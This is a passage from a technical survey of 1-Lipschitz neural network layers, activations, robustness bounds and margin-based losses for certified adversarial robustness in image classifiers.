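The proof that this layer is 1-Lipschitz uses the same slope condition as LipSDP. Let two inputs differ by d. The inputs to the activation then differ by u = Wd, and its outputs by some vector p. Each entry of p lies between 0 and the matching entry of u, so p · u ≥ ‖p‖². The layer's outputs differ by d − (2/s²)Wᵀp, and the squared length of that vector is

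‖d‖² − (4/s²) p · u + (4/s⁴) ‖Wᵀp‖².

Since Wᵀ stretches p by a factor of at most s, the last term is at most (4/s²)‖p‖², which is at most (4/s²) p · u. The last term therefore can't outweigh the middle term, so the outputs are no farther apart than the inputs.

With a single neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. The proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz depends on an accurate value of s. If power iteration underestimates s by 5%, the slope for positive x becomes −1.22, and the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

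SLL layers, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layers, remove that risk. They compute

l(x) = x − 2WᵀTσ(Wx + b),

where the diagonal matrix T holds a separate factor for each neuron in place of 1/s². The factors are T = Q⁻²D². Here Q is a diagonal matrix of learned positive scales, and D holds the AOL factors for the matrix WᵀQ⁻¹. The proof for CPL carries over, with the AOL bound doing the work of the spectral norm.

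The sandwich layer has no skip connection. It puts the activation between two matrices, and in its simplest form it computes

l(x) = √2 · Aᵀσ(√2 · Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

An extended Cayley transform produces A and B together. The condition on A and B makes one small where the other is large, and combined with the slope condition, this makes the whole layer 1-Lipschitz. Bounding the two matrices separately gives a looser product bound, which can be as high as 2. Without the two factors of √2, the layer would still be 1-Lipschitz, but setting A = B = I/√2 would halve the slope instead of reproducing the plain activation σ(x + b).

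### Steps that stay on the orthogonal matrices

All the formulas above run on every training step, and the gradient has to pass through them. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Let G be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the step size. The basic update is

S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), W ← W · exp(−ηS).

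S is skew-symmetric, so exp(−ηS) and its product with W are both orthogonal. Suppose W = I and G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3). Then S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which leaves out the part of the gradient that would have changed lengths, and the update is a rotation by the angle η.

Computing the full exponential takes a lot of compute, but large models train with small steps, so the matrix in the exponent is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop after the squared term if the matrix has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, add terms as the norm grows, and compute the full exponential when it reaches 1. For norms below 0.05, the error stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million per step, which could add up to 0.2% in every layer over 10,000 steps.

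Two corrections keep the training stable. After each pass through the training data, the program decomposes every matrix into rotations and singular values and sets all the singular values to 1, which gives the nearest orthogonal matrix. Every few steps, it goes back to an earlier matrix and applies half of the total rotation since then, which smooths the training path. Without the resets, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about one percentage point.

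Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications, which is largely why Hu and colleagues could train models with one to two billion parameters. They also train in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding the rotation Q from the Cayley example to bfloat16 gives entries of 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the rounded matrix stretches every vector by 0.16%. Thirty-two layers with that error would raise the constant to 1.05.

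### Why a constrained kernel is not enough

Convolutional layers need separate treatment because their Lipschitz constant can exceed the spectral norm of the kernel, the small set of weights that slides across the image. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 for a one-dimensional signal has spectral norm 1 as a 1×3 matrix. But the windows overlap, so each number away from the edges of the signal contributes to three outputs. If the signal consists of ones, every output away from the edges is √3, so the layer stretches long constant signals by a factor of almost √3.

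*Parseval Networks* shows that for a kernel of width 2k + 1, the overlap can multiply the constant by at most √(2k + 1), so the method divides the layer's output by that number. For a 3×3 kernel on images, the divisor is 3. This division keeps the constant within the bound but can shrink the output more than necessary. For example, the kernel (0, 1, 0) only copies its input, but after the division it shrinks the input by a factor of √3, and ten such layers shrink it by a factor of 243.

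If a convolution wraps around at the edges, the Fourier transform splits it into small matrices, one for each frequency, as in Gram iteration. The transform preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz if and only if each matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Cayley and BRO layers apply their formulas to each frequency's matrix separately.

The number of matrices grows with the size of the image. A 32×32-pixel image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel) has 1,024 frequencies, each with its own 64×64 matrix of complex numbers. A 3×3 kernel has only nine 64×64 matrices of real numbers. At 224×224 pixels, a common size for photographs, there are 50,176 frequencies. Converting the result back would produce a kernel as large as the image, so the finished network still has to compute Fourier transforms each time it runs.

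Wrapping around also mixes opposite edges of the image. BRO layers reduce this mixing by surrounding the image with zeros and cropping the output. Cropping cannot increase lengths, so the bound still holds, but the layer no longer preserves every length.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the matrix exponential by repeatedly convolving the input with a skew-symmetric kernel and adding up the terms of the exponential series. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual settings as five terms in training and twelve at inference, so each layer needs several times as much computation as a plain convolution. Cutting off the series can also push the Lipschitz constant above 1, according to earlier work that Lai and colleagues cite.

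### Building an orthogonal kernel from small pieces

Li and colleagues' method, BCOP, constructs the kernel directly. It relies on a simple way to mix neighbouring pixels while preserving the signal's norm. In a signal with two channels, shifting the second channel by one pixel and leaving the first in place preserves the norm, because every value is kept. Written as a convolution, this shift is a kernel of width two, [P, I − P], where P is the matrix that keeps only the first channel. The kernel preserves the norm for any orthogonal projection P, because it rotates the channels, shifts some of them and rotates them back.

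Chaining such pieces horizontally and vertically, along with one orthogonal matrix that acts on each pixel's channels, gives an orthogonal kernel of any width. Once the pieces and the matrix are multiplied together, the kernel runs as an ordinary convolution.

However, the set of orthogonal convolutions falls into separate pieces, and gradient descent can't move between them. For one-dimensional signals with n channels and kernel width K, Li and colleagues count 2(K − 1)n + 2 pieces, or 258 for 64 channels and width three. The rank of each P, the number of dimensions it keeps, can't change gradually, and BCOP fixes it at half the number of channels. Doubling the channels lets this single piece represent everything the construction could express with the original number, but quadruples the number of parameters. In two dimensions, the construction can't represent some orthogonal convolutions,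 whatever ranks are chosen.

BCOP also didn't properly support strides, where the kernel moves s pixels at a time, shrinking the output. The usual workaround folds each s×s block of pixels into the channels, which multiplies the number of input channels by s². The time to orthogonalise a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so for s = 2, orthogonalisation takes 64 times as long.

Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, solved this with a second kind of kernel. They proved that if a kernel is exactly as wide as the stride, reshaping it into a matrix and making that matrix orthogonal does give an orthogonal convolution. The windows don't overlap in this case, so the problem with the kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 disappears. Their adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) merges a BCOP kernel with a kernel of this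 second kind. For a 3×3 kernel with stride two, both parts are 2×2. The number of channels between them has to be chosen so that both parts preserve lengths in the same sense, since combining a part that preserves all lengths with one that collapses some directions generally breaks orthogonality.

They measured the cost on ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, with 224×224 images. The table shows training time as a multiple of the time with ordinary convolutions:

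| Layer | 128 images per batch | 512 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| AOC | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| BCOP | 2.85 | 2.03 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | not reported |
| SOC | 4.86 | not reported |

AOC's overhead falls with larger batches because the program builds the kernel only once per batch. After training, the network runs within a few per cent of ordinary speed.

*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes the method. The library tests each layer by computing its singular values, and these tests exposed a mistake in published code for an activation function. The code omitted a factor of 1/√2, which gave the function a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of the theoretical value of 1. For some methods, the tests accept singular values that are off by up to 0.005, an error that could compound to 16% over 30 layers.

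### LipNeXt's shift in place of convolution

LipNeXt drops convolutions because of a theorem stated by Hu and colleagues. A single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign.

Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has at least two non-zero weights, of which a is the leftmost and z the rightmost. An input with a single bright pixel produces a copy of the kernel. Choose two such inputs so that the copies overlap only where a meets z. The inputs are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves lengths would keep them perpendicular. But the inner product of the outputs is a · z, which isn't zero, so the convolution doesn't preserve lengths. The same argument works in two dimensions.

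The theorem requires that the image not be too small, a condition Hu and colleagues leave out. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length, because its shifted copies always overlap in more than one place. For a k×k kernel, having at least 2k − 1 pixels on each side of the image is enough, so such cases don't arise at the sizes used in practice.

If a learned single-channel kernel can only produce a shift, the network can apply the shift directly. LipNeXt multiplies each pixel's channels by an orthogonal matrix R, moves some of the channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and multiplies by Rᵀ. BCOP's building block is the same kind of operation, but LipNeXt fixes the share of channels that move in each direction and learns only R. The layer then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation. Information spreads one pixel per layer, so distant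 parts of an image can interact only in a deep network.

A LipNeXt model reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a quarter of its channels were shifted, 62.2% when none were, and 79.0% when all were. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel makes the network lose information about where things were. They also add a learned number to each pixel position, because shifts that wrap around give the network no other information about where the edges are.

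### The 2024 comparison of seven layers

By 2024 there were many ways to build a 1-Lipschitz convolution, but each had its own architecture and training budget, so published scores were a poor basis for comparing the layers themselves. Prach and colleagues compared seven of them using the same basic convolutional network, loss function and optimiser. They used four model sizes between about 1.5 and 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay with 16 trial runs for each combination of layer, size and dataset. They limited training to 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so slower layers were trained on fewer images.

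The table gives the CRA at radius 36/255 after 24 hours, for the best model size in each case. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette has ten classes of larger ones.

| Layer | Extra work in the finished network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | none | 61.5% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | none | 61.5% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
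| CPL | a second convolution | 65.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 21.9% | not reported |
| SLL | a second convolution | 62.8% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | several convolutions | 66.3% | 21.2% | 78.4% |

SOC had the highest CRA on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it took about three times as long to train as an ordinary convolution. CPL came close to SOC and was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, so Prach and colleagues recommended it overall, despite numerical failures in some runs. They suggested AOL or BCOP when the trained network has to run fast. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower to train, and the largest LOT model didn't fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. The second-largest models usually did best, because the largest ones processed too little data in the allotted training time.

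Prach and colleagues found no sign that gradient attenuation held back AOL, CPL and SLL layers, even though these layers may shrink some directions. This goes against the argument for orthogonal matrices. Layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did best, followed by AOL and LOT, which start training as the identity. BCOP and Cayley, which have neither a skip connection nor an identity start, did worst. AOL, CPL and SLL become nearly orthogonal during training, which may partly explain these results, since they can gain the benefits of orthogonality without enforcing it from the start.

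Later work has made the ranking from the 2024 comparison out of date. AOC's faster code cut the overhead of BCOP to about an eighth in realistic settings. The same construction reached a CRA of 64.3% on CIFAR-10 with 41 million parameters, up from 58.2% with the original 2.6 million. Lai and colleagues compared layers in larger networks, with extra training images from a generative model. At radius 36/255, the CRA for LOT, SLL, Cayley, SOC and BRO lay between 76.4% and 78.3%. Cayley, one of the weakest in the 2024 comparison, was within a percentage point of the best. The amount of data and computing time appears to matter more than which of these formulas keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz.

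## Activation functions and what a bounded network can represent

The activation function between layers also limits what a network can compute, whichever formula keeps the weights bounded. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product bound. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but beyond some point it only reduced accuracy, and adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, so the networks were underfitting the data.

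The training images are far enough apart to allow much larger radii. If training images from two classes are always more than c apart, a function can equal 1 at every image of one class and −1 at every image of the other, and change linearly to 0 at distance c/2 from each. This function has Lipschitz constant 2/c and certifies every training image up to a radius of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, which would allow a radius of 2.29, more than five times the largest radius usually tested. Such a function would probably do badly on new images, but it shows that a small Lipschitz constant is compatible with large radii on the training data.

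### Why ReLU loses slope

Huster and colleagues traced the problem to |x|. It is 1-Lipschitz, but the two-neuron ReLU network for it, as in the LipSDP example, has a product bound of 2. They proved that no ReLU network for |x| can have a smaller one when distance is measured as the largest change in any single coordinate (the ∞-norm). The proof adds the total change in a function's slope along a line to the sizes of its slopes at the two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. Applying ReLU never increases this total, and the total for a network with product bound k is at most 2k, so |x| needs a product bound of at least 2. Each further bend in a zigzag function raises the product bound it needs.

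They added that the limit also applies to spectral norms, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ∞-norm. That inequality is false, since the single column (1, 1) has ∞-norm 1 and spectral norm √2.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves a weaker statement for spectral norms. If every weight matrix in a single-output ReLU network has spectral norm at most 1, the network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. No such network can compute |x| exactly, because |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 but is not linear.

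A ReLU network whose weight matrices cannot lengthen a vector must be linear if its gradient has length 1 at almost every input. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting with the last layer's weight vector, whose length is at most 1, and multiplying it in turn by activation slopes and weight matrices. None of these steps can lengthen the vector, so the gradient has length 1 only if none of them shortens it. ReLU sets the entry of every neuron that is off to zero, so every neuron with a non-zero entry must be on for almost every input, and the vector passes through the activation unchanged. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so the gradient is the same at almost every input, which makes the network linear.

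A bounded ReLU network therefore has to lose some slope to be non-linear. Scaling both layers of the |x| network down to spectral norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Anil and colleagues observed a smaller loss on MNIST, where a ReLU network with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant capped at 10 had a maximum slope close to 8 on the training data. As they tightened the constraint, more neurons stayed on most of the time, and in the worst case about 10% were always on and so added no non-linearity.

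### Sorting instead of discarding

One remedy is GroupSort, an activation that preserves the length of the gradient, a property called gradient norm preservation. GroupSort divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and replaces a pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so near almost every input it acts as a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal and therefore preserves length. The permutation depends on the input, so the layer is still non-linear.

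A two-layer network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly when both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|.

Anil and colleagues then proved that, on any closed and bounded set, MaxMin networks can come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. But the theorem constrains the weights differently from most of the layers described so far. When the distance between inputs is Euclidean, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1.

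The proof depends on these norms because it places two networks side by side and uses MaxMin to take the larger or smaller of their outputs. Repeating this step can build any 1-Lipschitz function from simple pieces. Stacking two first-layer matrices of spectral norm 1 can give a matrix of spectral norm √2, so the construction fails under a spectral-norm constraint. Anil and colleagues left that case open, but in practice they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate.

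One experiment trained networks with spectral-norm constraints to distinguish two distributions at Wasserstein distance 1. The score was the network's average output on one distribution minus its average on the other. No 1-Lipschitz function can score above 1, and a cone of slope 1 reaches that score.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
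|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 512 inputs, extra depth helped MaxMin networks much more than ReLU networks. Sorting a whole layer worked best in this setting, but Anil and colleagues found that it was often harder to train than MaxMin.

### A zigzag that MaxMin can't compute

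Prach and Lampert (2023) proved in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that no MaxMin network with spectral norms of at most 1 can compute a certain zigzag function exactly on the whole number line. The function has slope 1 up to −1/2, slope −1 from −1/2 to 1/2, and slope 1 after that.

MaxMin has the same expressive power here as the absolute value, which folds the line and brings the values at −x and x close together. Folding a coordinate that depends on x loses distance in proportion to x. The zigzag rises by 2x − 2 between −x and x, which is only 2 less than the maximum of 2x, however large x is.

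The N-activation is this zigzag with two learned turning points. With only two neurons per layer, networks that use it can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable with finitely many pieces. Prach and Lampert describe it as a competitive replacement for MaxMin in image classification, so the additional functions it can represent seem to matter less there than when fitting the zigzag.

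They also trained small MaxMin networks to fit the zigzag between −3 and 3, and concluded from the poor results that even a close approximation seemed impossible. A proof from November 2026 shows that close approximations exist, though they may require a much larger network than the three layers of 40 neurons they trained.

### What ReLU networks can approximate

The first positive results for ReLU used skip connections. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) studies layers of the same form as the convex potential layer, with ReLU as the activation. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, the convex potential layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + r, x₂ − r), where r = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). This equals (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), so ReLU with a skip connection can reproduce MaxMin. Murari et al. proved that networks of these layers can approximate any scalar-valued 1-Lipschitz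 function arbitrarily well on a bounded set.

The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't separately bound the weights of the first linear map, so it doesn't cover the usual implementations, which do. Murari and colleagues closed this gap with a second design that explicitly constrains every layer and uses only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs. For functions with several outputs, however, their approximating networks were not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, and a certificate requires that property.

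*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) settled the case of plain ReLU networks by proving that those whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set, for any number of inputs and outputs. The proof checker Lean verified the argument.

The proof only has to handle a finite number of sample inputs. If these are close enough together, the network also stays near the target function between them, because it is 1-Lipschitz. Each sample x with target output y starts as the longer vector (x, 0), and the network moves it to (0, y) in J small turns. Each turn also scales the vectors by cos(90°/J). After all J turns, the vectors have been scaled by 0.5 for J = 2, 0.88 for J = 10 and 0.988 for J = 100, so a deep enough network shrinks them very little.

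Every turn consists of many small operations that rotate the vector, cap one coordinate at a fixed value, and rotate the vector back. ReLU can cap a coordinate because min(t, c) = c − ReLU(c − t). A layer leaves the other coordinates unchanged by adding a constant large enough to make them positive for every input in the bounded set, applying ReLU, and then subtracting the constant.

The theorem also resolves the question Anil and colleagues left open about MaxMin with spectral norms. MaxMin applied to z and 0 gives ReLU(z) as its larger output, so MaxMin networks can represent every function these ReLU networks can. The theorem is consistent with the earlier limits, because these ReLU networks can approximate |x| closely but can't equal it, and the ∞-norm limit still holds.

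No one has proved how wide or deep a network with several outputs must be to reach a given accuracy. Goujon's construction may need enormous depth, and the theorem does not guarantee that training would find the right weights. ReLU's poor results in the experiments therefore do not contradict the proof.

### Classifying needs less than representing

A classifier's prediction depends only on which logit is largest, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant changes their slope but not the prediction. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) start from this fact in *Pay attention to your loss*. If an unconstrained network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every input the same way. Its accuracy, its certified radii and the true distance from each input to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, are also the same.

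Under a mild technical condition, every two-class decision boundary provably belongs to some 1-Lipschitz function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. That function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It gives the largest possible certificates for that boundary, since each equals the true distance. If the two classes are separated by any positive distance, a 1-Lipschitz network can classify them without error.

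Béthune and colleagues tested whether real networks have this flexibility by assigning random labels to the training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A 1-Lipschitz network learned 99.96% of the labels, so the constraint doesn't prevent memorisation. However, memorising random labels doesn't help a network classify new images.

They therefore blame the loss function for much of the poor accuracy reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. The standard cross-entropy loss rewards large logits, which an unconstrained network can produce by scaling up its weights. Because a 1-Lipschitz network can't scale its logits freely, minimising the loss may widen the margins on most examples at the expense of getting a few difficult ones right. In a toy problem where 10% of each class lay in a separate small cluster, the network ignored the small clusters until the loss multiplied the logits by a large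 enough factor.

Béthune and colleagues varied this factor on CIFAR-10, along with the corresponding settings of two other losses. They found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, with a small convolutional network reaching 88.2% accuracy on validation images at the most accurate end. The classifier at the other extreme has the largest average certified radius, counting radii for wrong answers as negative. They prove that this classifier can be little better than a coin flip even when the two classes don't overlap.

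The gap between training and test loss provably vanishes for 1-Lipschitz networks as the training set grows. With a fixed training set, though, multiplying the logits by a larger factor can lead to overfitting.

### The law of robustness

None of these existence results limits the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that size matters if a model has to fit noisy data smoothly. For n training examples with d input numbers each, and a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

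(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label for a given input, and ε is how far the training error falls below it.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, so σ² is greater than zero.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, measured by squared error.
- Small changes in the parameters change the model's outputs only slightly, and the parameters themselves are not extremely large.
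- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a Lipschitz function of a random input rarely strays far from its average, and more rarely in higher dimensions. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels of 1 or −1 chosen by coin flips. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't often be near both values, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly exp(p) functions. If p is much smaller than nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits.

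MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. If the images are scaled to length about 1 and we ignore the unknown constants, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about √784 = 28. Lowering this to about 1 would take 47 million parameters. The bound is essentially the best possible, because a function with a small bump around each training example fits all the labels with n(d + 1) parameters.

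*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) proves a related law for randomly labelled points on a sphere, without assuming isoperimetry. For a network with one hidden layer of k neurons and bounded weights, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/k), so keeping this constant small while fitting n examples takes about one neuron per example. The lower bound falls exponentially with depth, and about log n layers are needed for a small Lipschitz constant. The numerical factor in the general theorem is only about 0.007, so the result is more useful for understanding how the requirement grows than for estimating the Lipschitz constant of an actual network.

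Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on the weights for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Networks with two hidden layers still need the limit, since Bubeck and Sellke found such networks with huge weights that violate the law. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, showed that a weaker form of isoperimetry is enough in some cases. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to common classification losses, and a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any bounded distribution of inputs. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the law constrains networks very little without some assumption about the inputs.

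### Whether the two claims conflict

The 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels is consistent with the law, because the law concerns how closely outputs match the labels in value, while Béthune and colleagues only require outputs with the right sign. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant 28 outputs exactly 1 or −1 to match each label. Dividing it by 28 makes it 1-Lipschitz and keeps every sign, but the outputs are now 1/28 and −1/28. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.93, which is 0.07 below the noise level of 1, and the law's lower bound shrinks in proportion to that gap.

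The certified radius is 1/28 both before and after the division. For two classes and a single output, this radius is the output's size divided by the Lipschitz constant. The law therefore limits the radius that a model of a given size can certify while it fits noise.

A certificate can understate the true distance to the decision boundary, so a small model might be more robust than its Lipschitz constant shows. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) rule this out for a finite collection of classifiers. They assume isoperimetry and that every classifier in the collection makes some errors on new data. If d is large and one classifier fits its training data clearly better than any in the collection could do on new data, then its average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(log N/(nd)), where N is the number of classifiers and log N takes the place of p.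 They also measured this distance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it grew as they made the networks wider.

The two claims are therefore compatible. A 1-Lipschitz network can realise any decision boundary, including one that separates random labels, but if the network is small, the boundary must pass close to typical inputs. The function with large radii that Huster and colleagues described is consistent with this, because it stores every training image. For MNIST that takes about 47 million numbers, as many as the law would require.

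The law sets no limit if the labels contain no noise, or if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. Prach and Lampert also consider the law irrelevant to their work, because they want good results on new data rather than zero training loss. Where the law does apply, network size is a possible cause of poor results, along with the loss and the finite data. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they called the discussion highly speculative because it depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs. The LipNeXt models with one to two billion parameters are well below that range.

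## Training for large margins and the accuracy it costs

The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is its margin divided by √2. The size of that margin depends on the training loss, because nothing in the layers makes it large. Losses designed to widen the margin usually lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

### Why an accurate network can have tiny radii

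Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. If a 1-Lipschitz network's correct logit leads by 0.02 on every image, its accuracy is 100%, but its certified radius is only 0.014, a tenth of the smallest standard test radius (36/255).

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, produced this situation on purpose. They used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. But they first rescaled the logits s, so that the probabilities came from

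softmax(s / (std(s) + t) − y),

where std(s) is the standard deviation of the logits, t is a constant, and y is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With t = 0, halving every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so training has no reason to keep margins large. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its CRA at radius 36/255 was 0.0%. With t = 0.1, the size of the logits affects the loss, and the same architecture reached 76.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 61.7%.

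Brau and colleagues warn that any bounded network will give certificates close to zero if its training doesn't reward larger margins. Plain cross-entropy does reward them, because for two classes and a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps falling as m grows. A 1-Lipschitz network can't raise m by scaling up its weights, so it has to move the decision boundary away from the images. In one comparison by Lai and colleagues, a 1-Lipschitz network trained with plain cross-entropy reached a CRA of 62.1% at 36/255, so the radii are tiny only if the loss doesn't penalize small margins.

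A large margin is little evidence of robustness in a network without a known Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

### Asking for a margin in the loss

An image counts towards the CRA at radius ε if the margin M exceeds √2 · L · ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

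max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, the target margin is 0.2. A margin of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15, and any margin above 0.2 gives a loss of zero.

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, is a smooth version of this. It subtracts √2 · L · ε from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so a low loss requires that logit to exceed every other by more than this amount. The method estimates L during training, so lowering L also reduces the loss.

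With 1-Lipschitz layers, L is fixed and the handicap becomes a free setting. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, the paper that introduced AOL, call it the offset u and add a temperature t. Their loss is

−t · log q,

where q is the true class's entry in softmax((s − u·y)/t). For two classes, this equals t · log(1 + exp((u − m)/t)), and the strength with which training pushes to widen a margin m is

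1 / (1 + exp((m − u)/t)).

They chose u = √2, which corresponds to a target radius of 1, and t = 1/4. An example with a margin of 0.5 then gets 97% of the full push, and one with a margin of 2 gets 9%.

### How temperature trades accuracy for radius

Two possible networks classify ten images from two classes, with no offset. Network A has a margin of 0.6 on nine images and −0.1 on the tenth, which it misclassifies. Network B has a margin of 0.1 on all ten. B is more accurate, but its certified radius is only 0.07, while A's is 0.42 on nine images.

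Training favors B at a temperature of 1/64, where the average loss is 0.01 for A and 0.00003 for B, but it favors A at a temperature of 1, where the losses are 0.47 and 0.64. At the low temperature, a margin of 0.1 already brings the loss close to zero, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from mistakes. Widening nine good margins reduces the average loss more than correcting one mistake does when the temperature is high.

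Prach and Lampert measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with their smallest AOL network. They raised the offset and the temperature together, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately.

| Offset | Temperature | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.35 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
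| 1.41 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 5.66 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 22.6 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Going from the second row to the third lowers clean accuracy by 7 points and raises CRA at 108/255 by about 15 points, while CRA at 36/255 barely changes. The last row is worse than the fourth at every radius. No setting is best for all purposes, so anyone who trains such a network has to decide in advance how large a perturbation to plan for.

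### An extra class for uncertified inputs

GloRo turns certification into a classification problem. It adds one more class, meaning "not certified", with the logit

runner-up logit + √2 · L · ε.

It then applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the new one. Suppose the logits are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, with L = 1 and ε = 36/255. The extra logit is the second-highest logit, 0.9, plus about 0.2, which gives 1.1. This exceeds the top logit of 1.0, so the prediction has no certificate at that radius. If the top logit were 1.2, the prediction would be certified. Because the extra logit depends on L, scaling up the network's weights can't produce certificates.

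EMMA, short for efficient margin maximisation, gives every rival class its own offset. In general form the loss is

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + mⱼ − s_true)),

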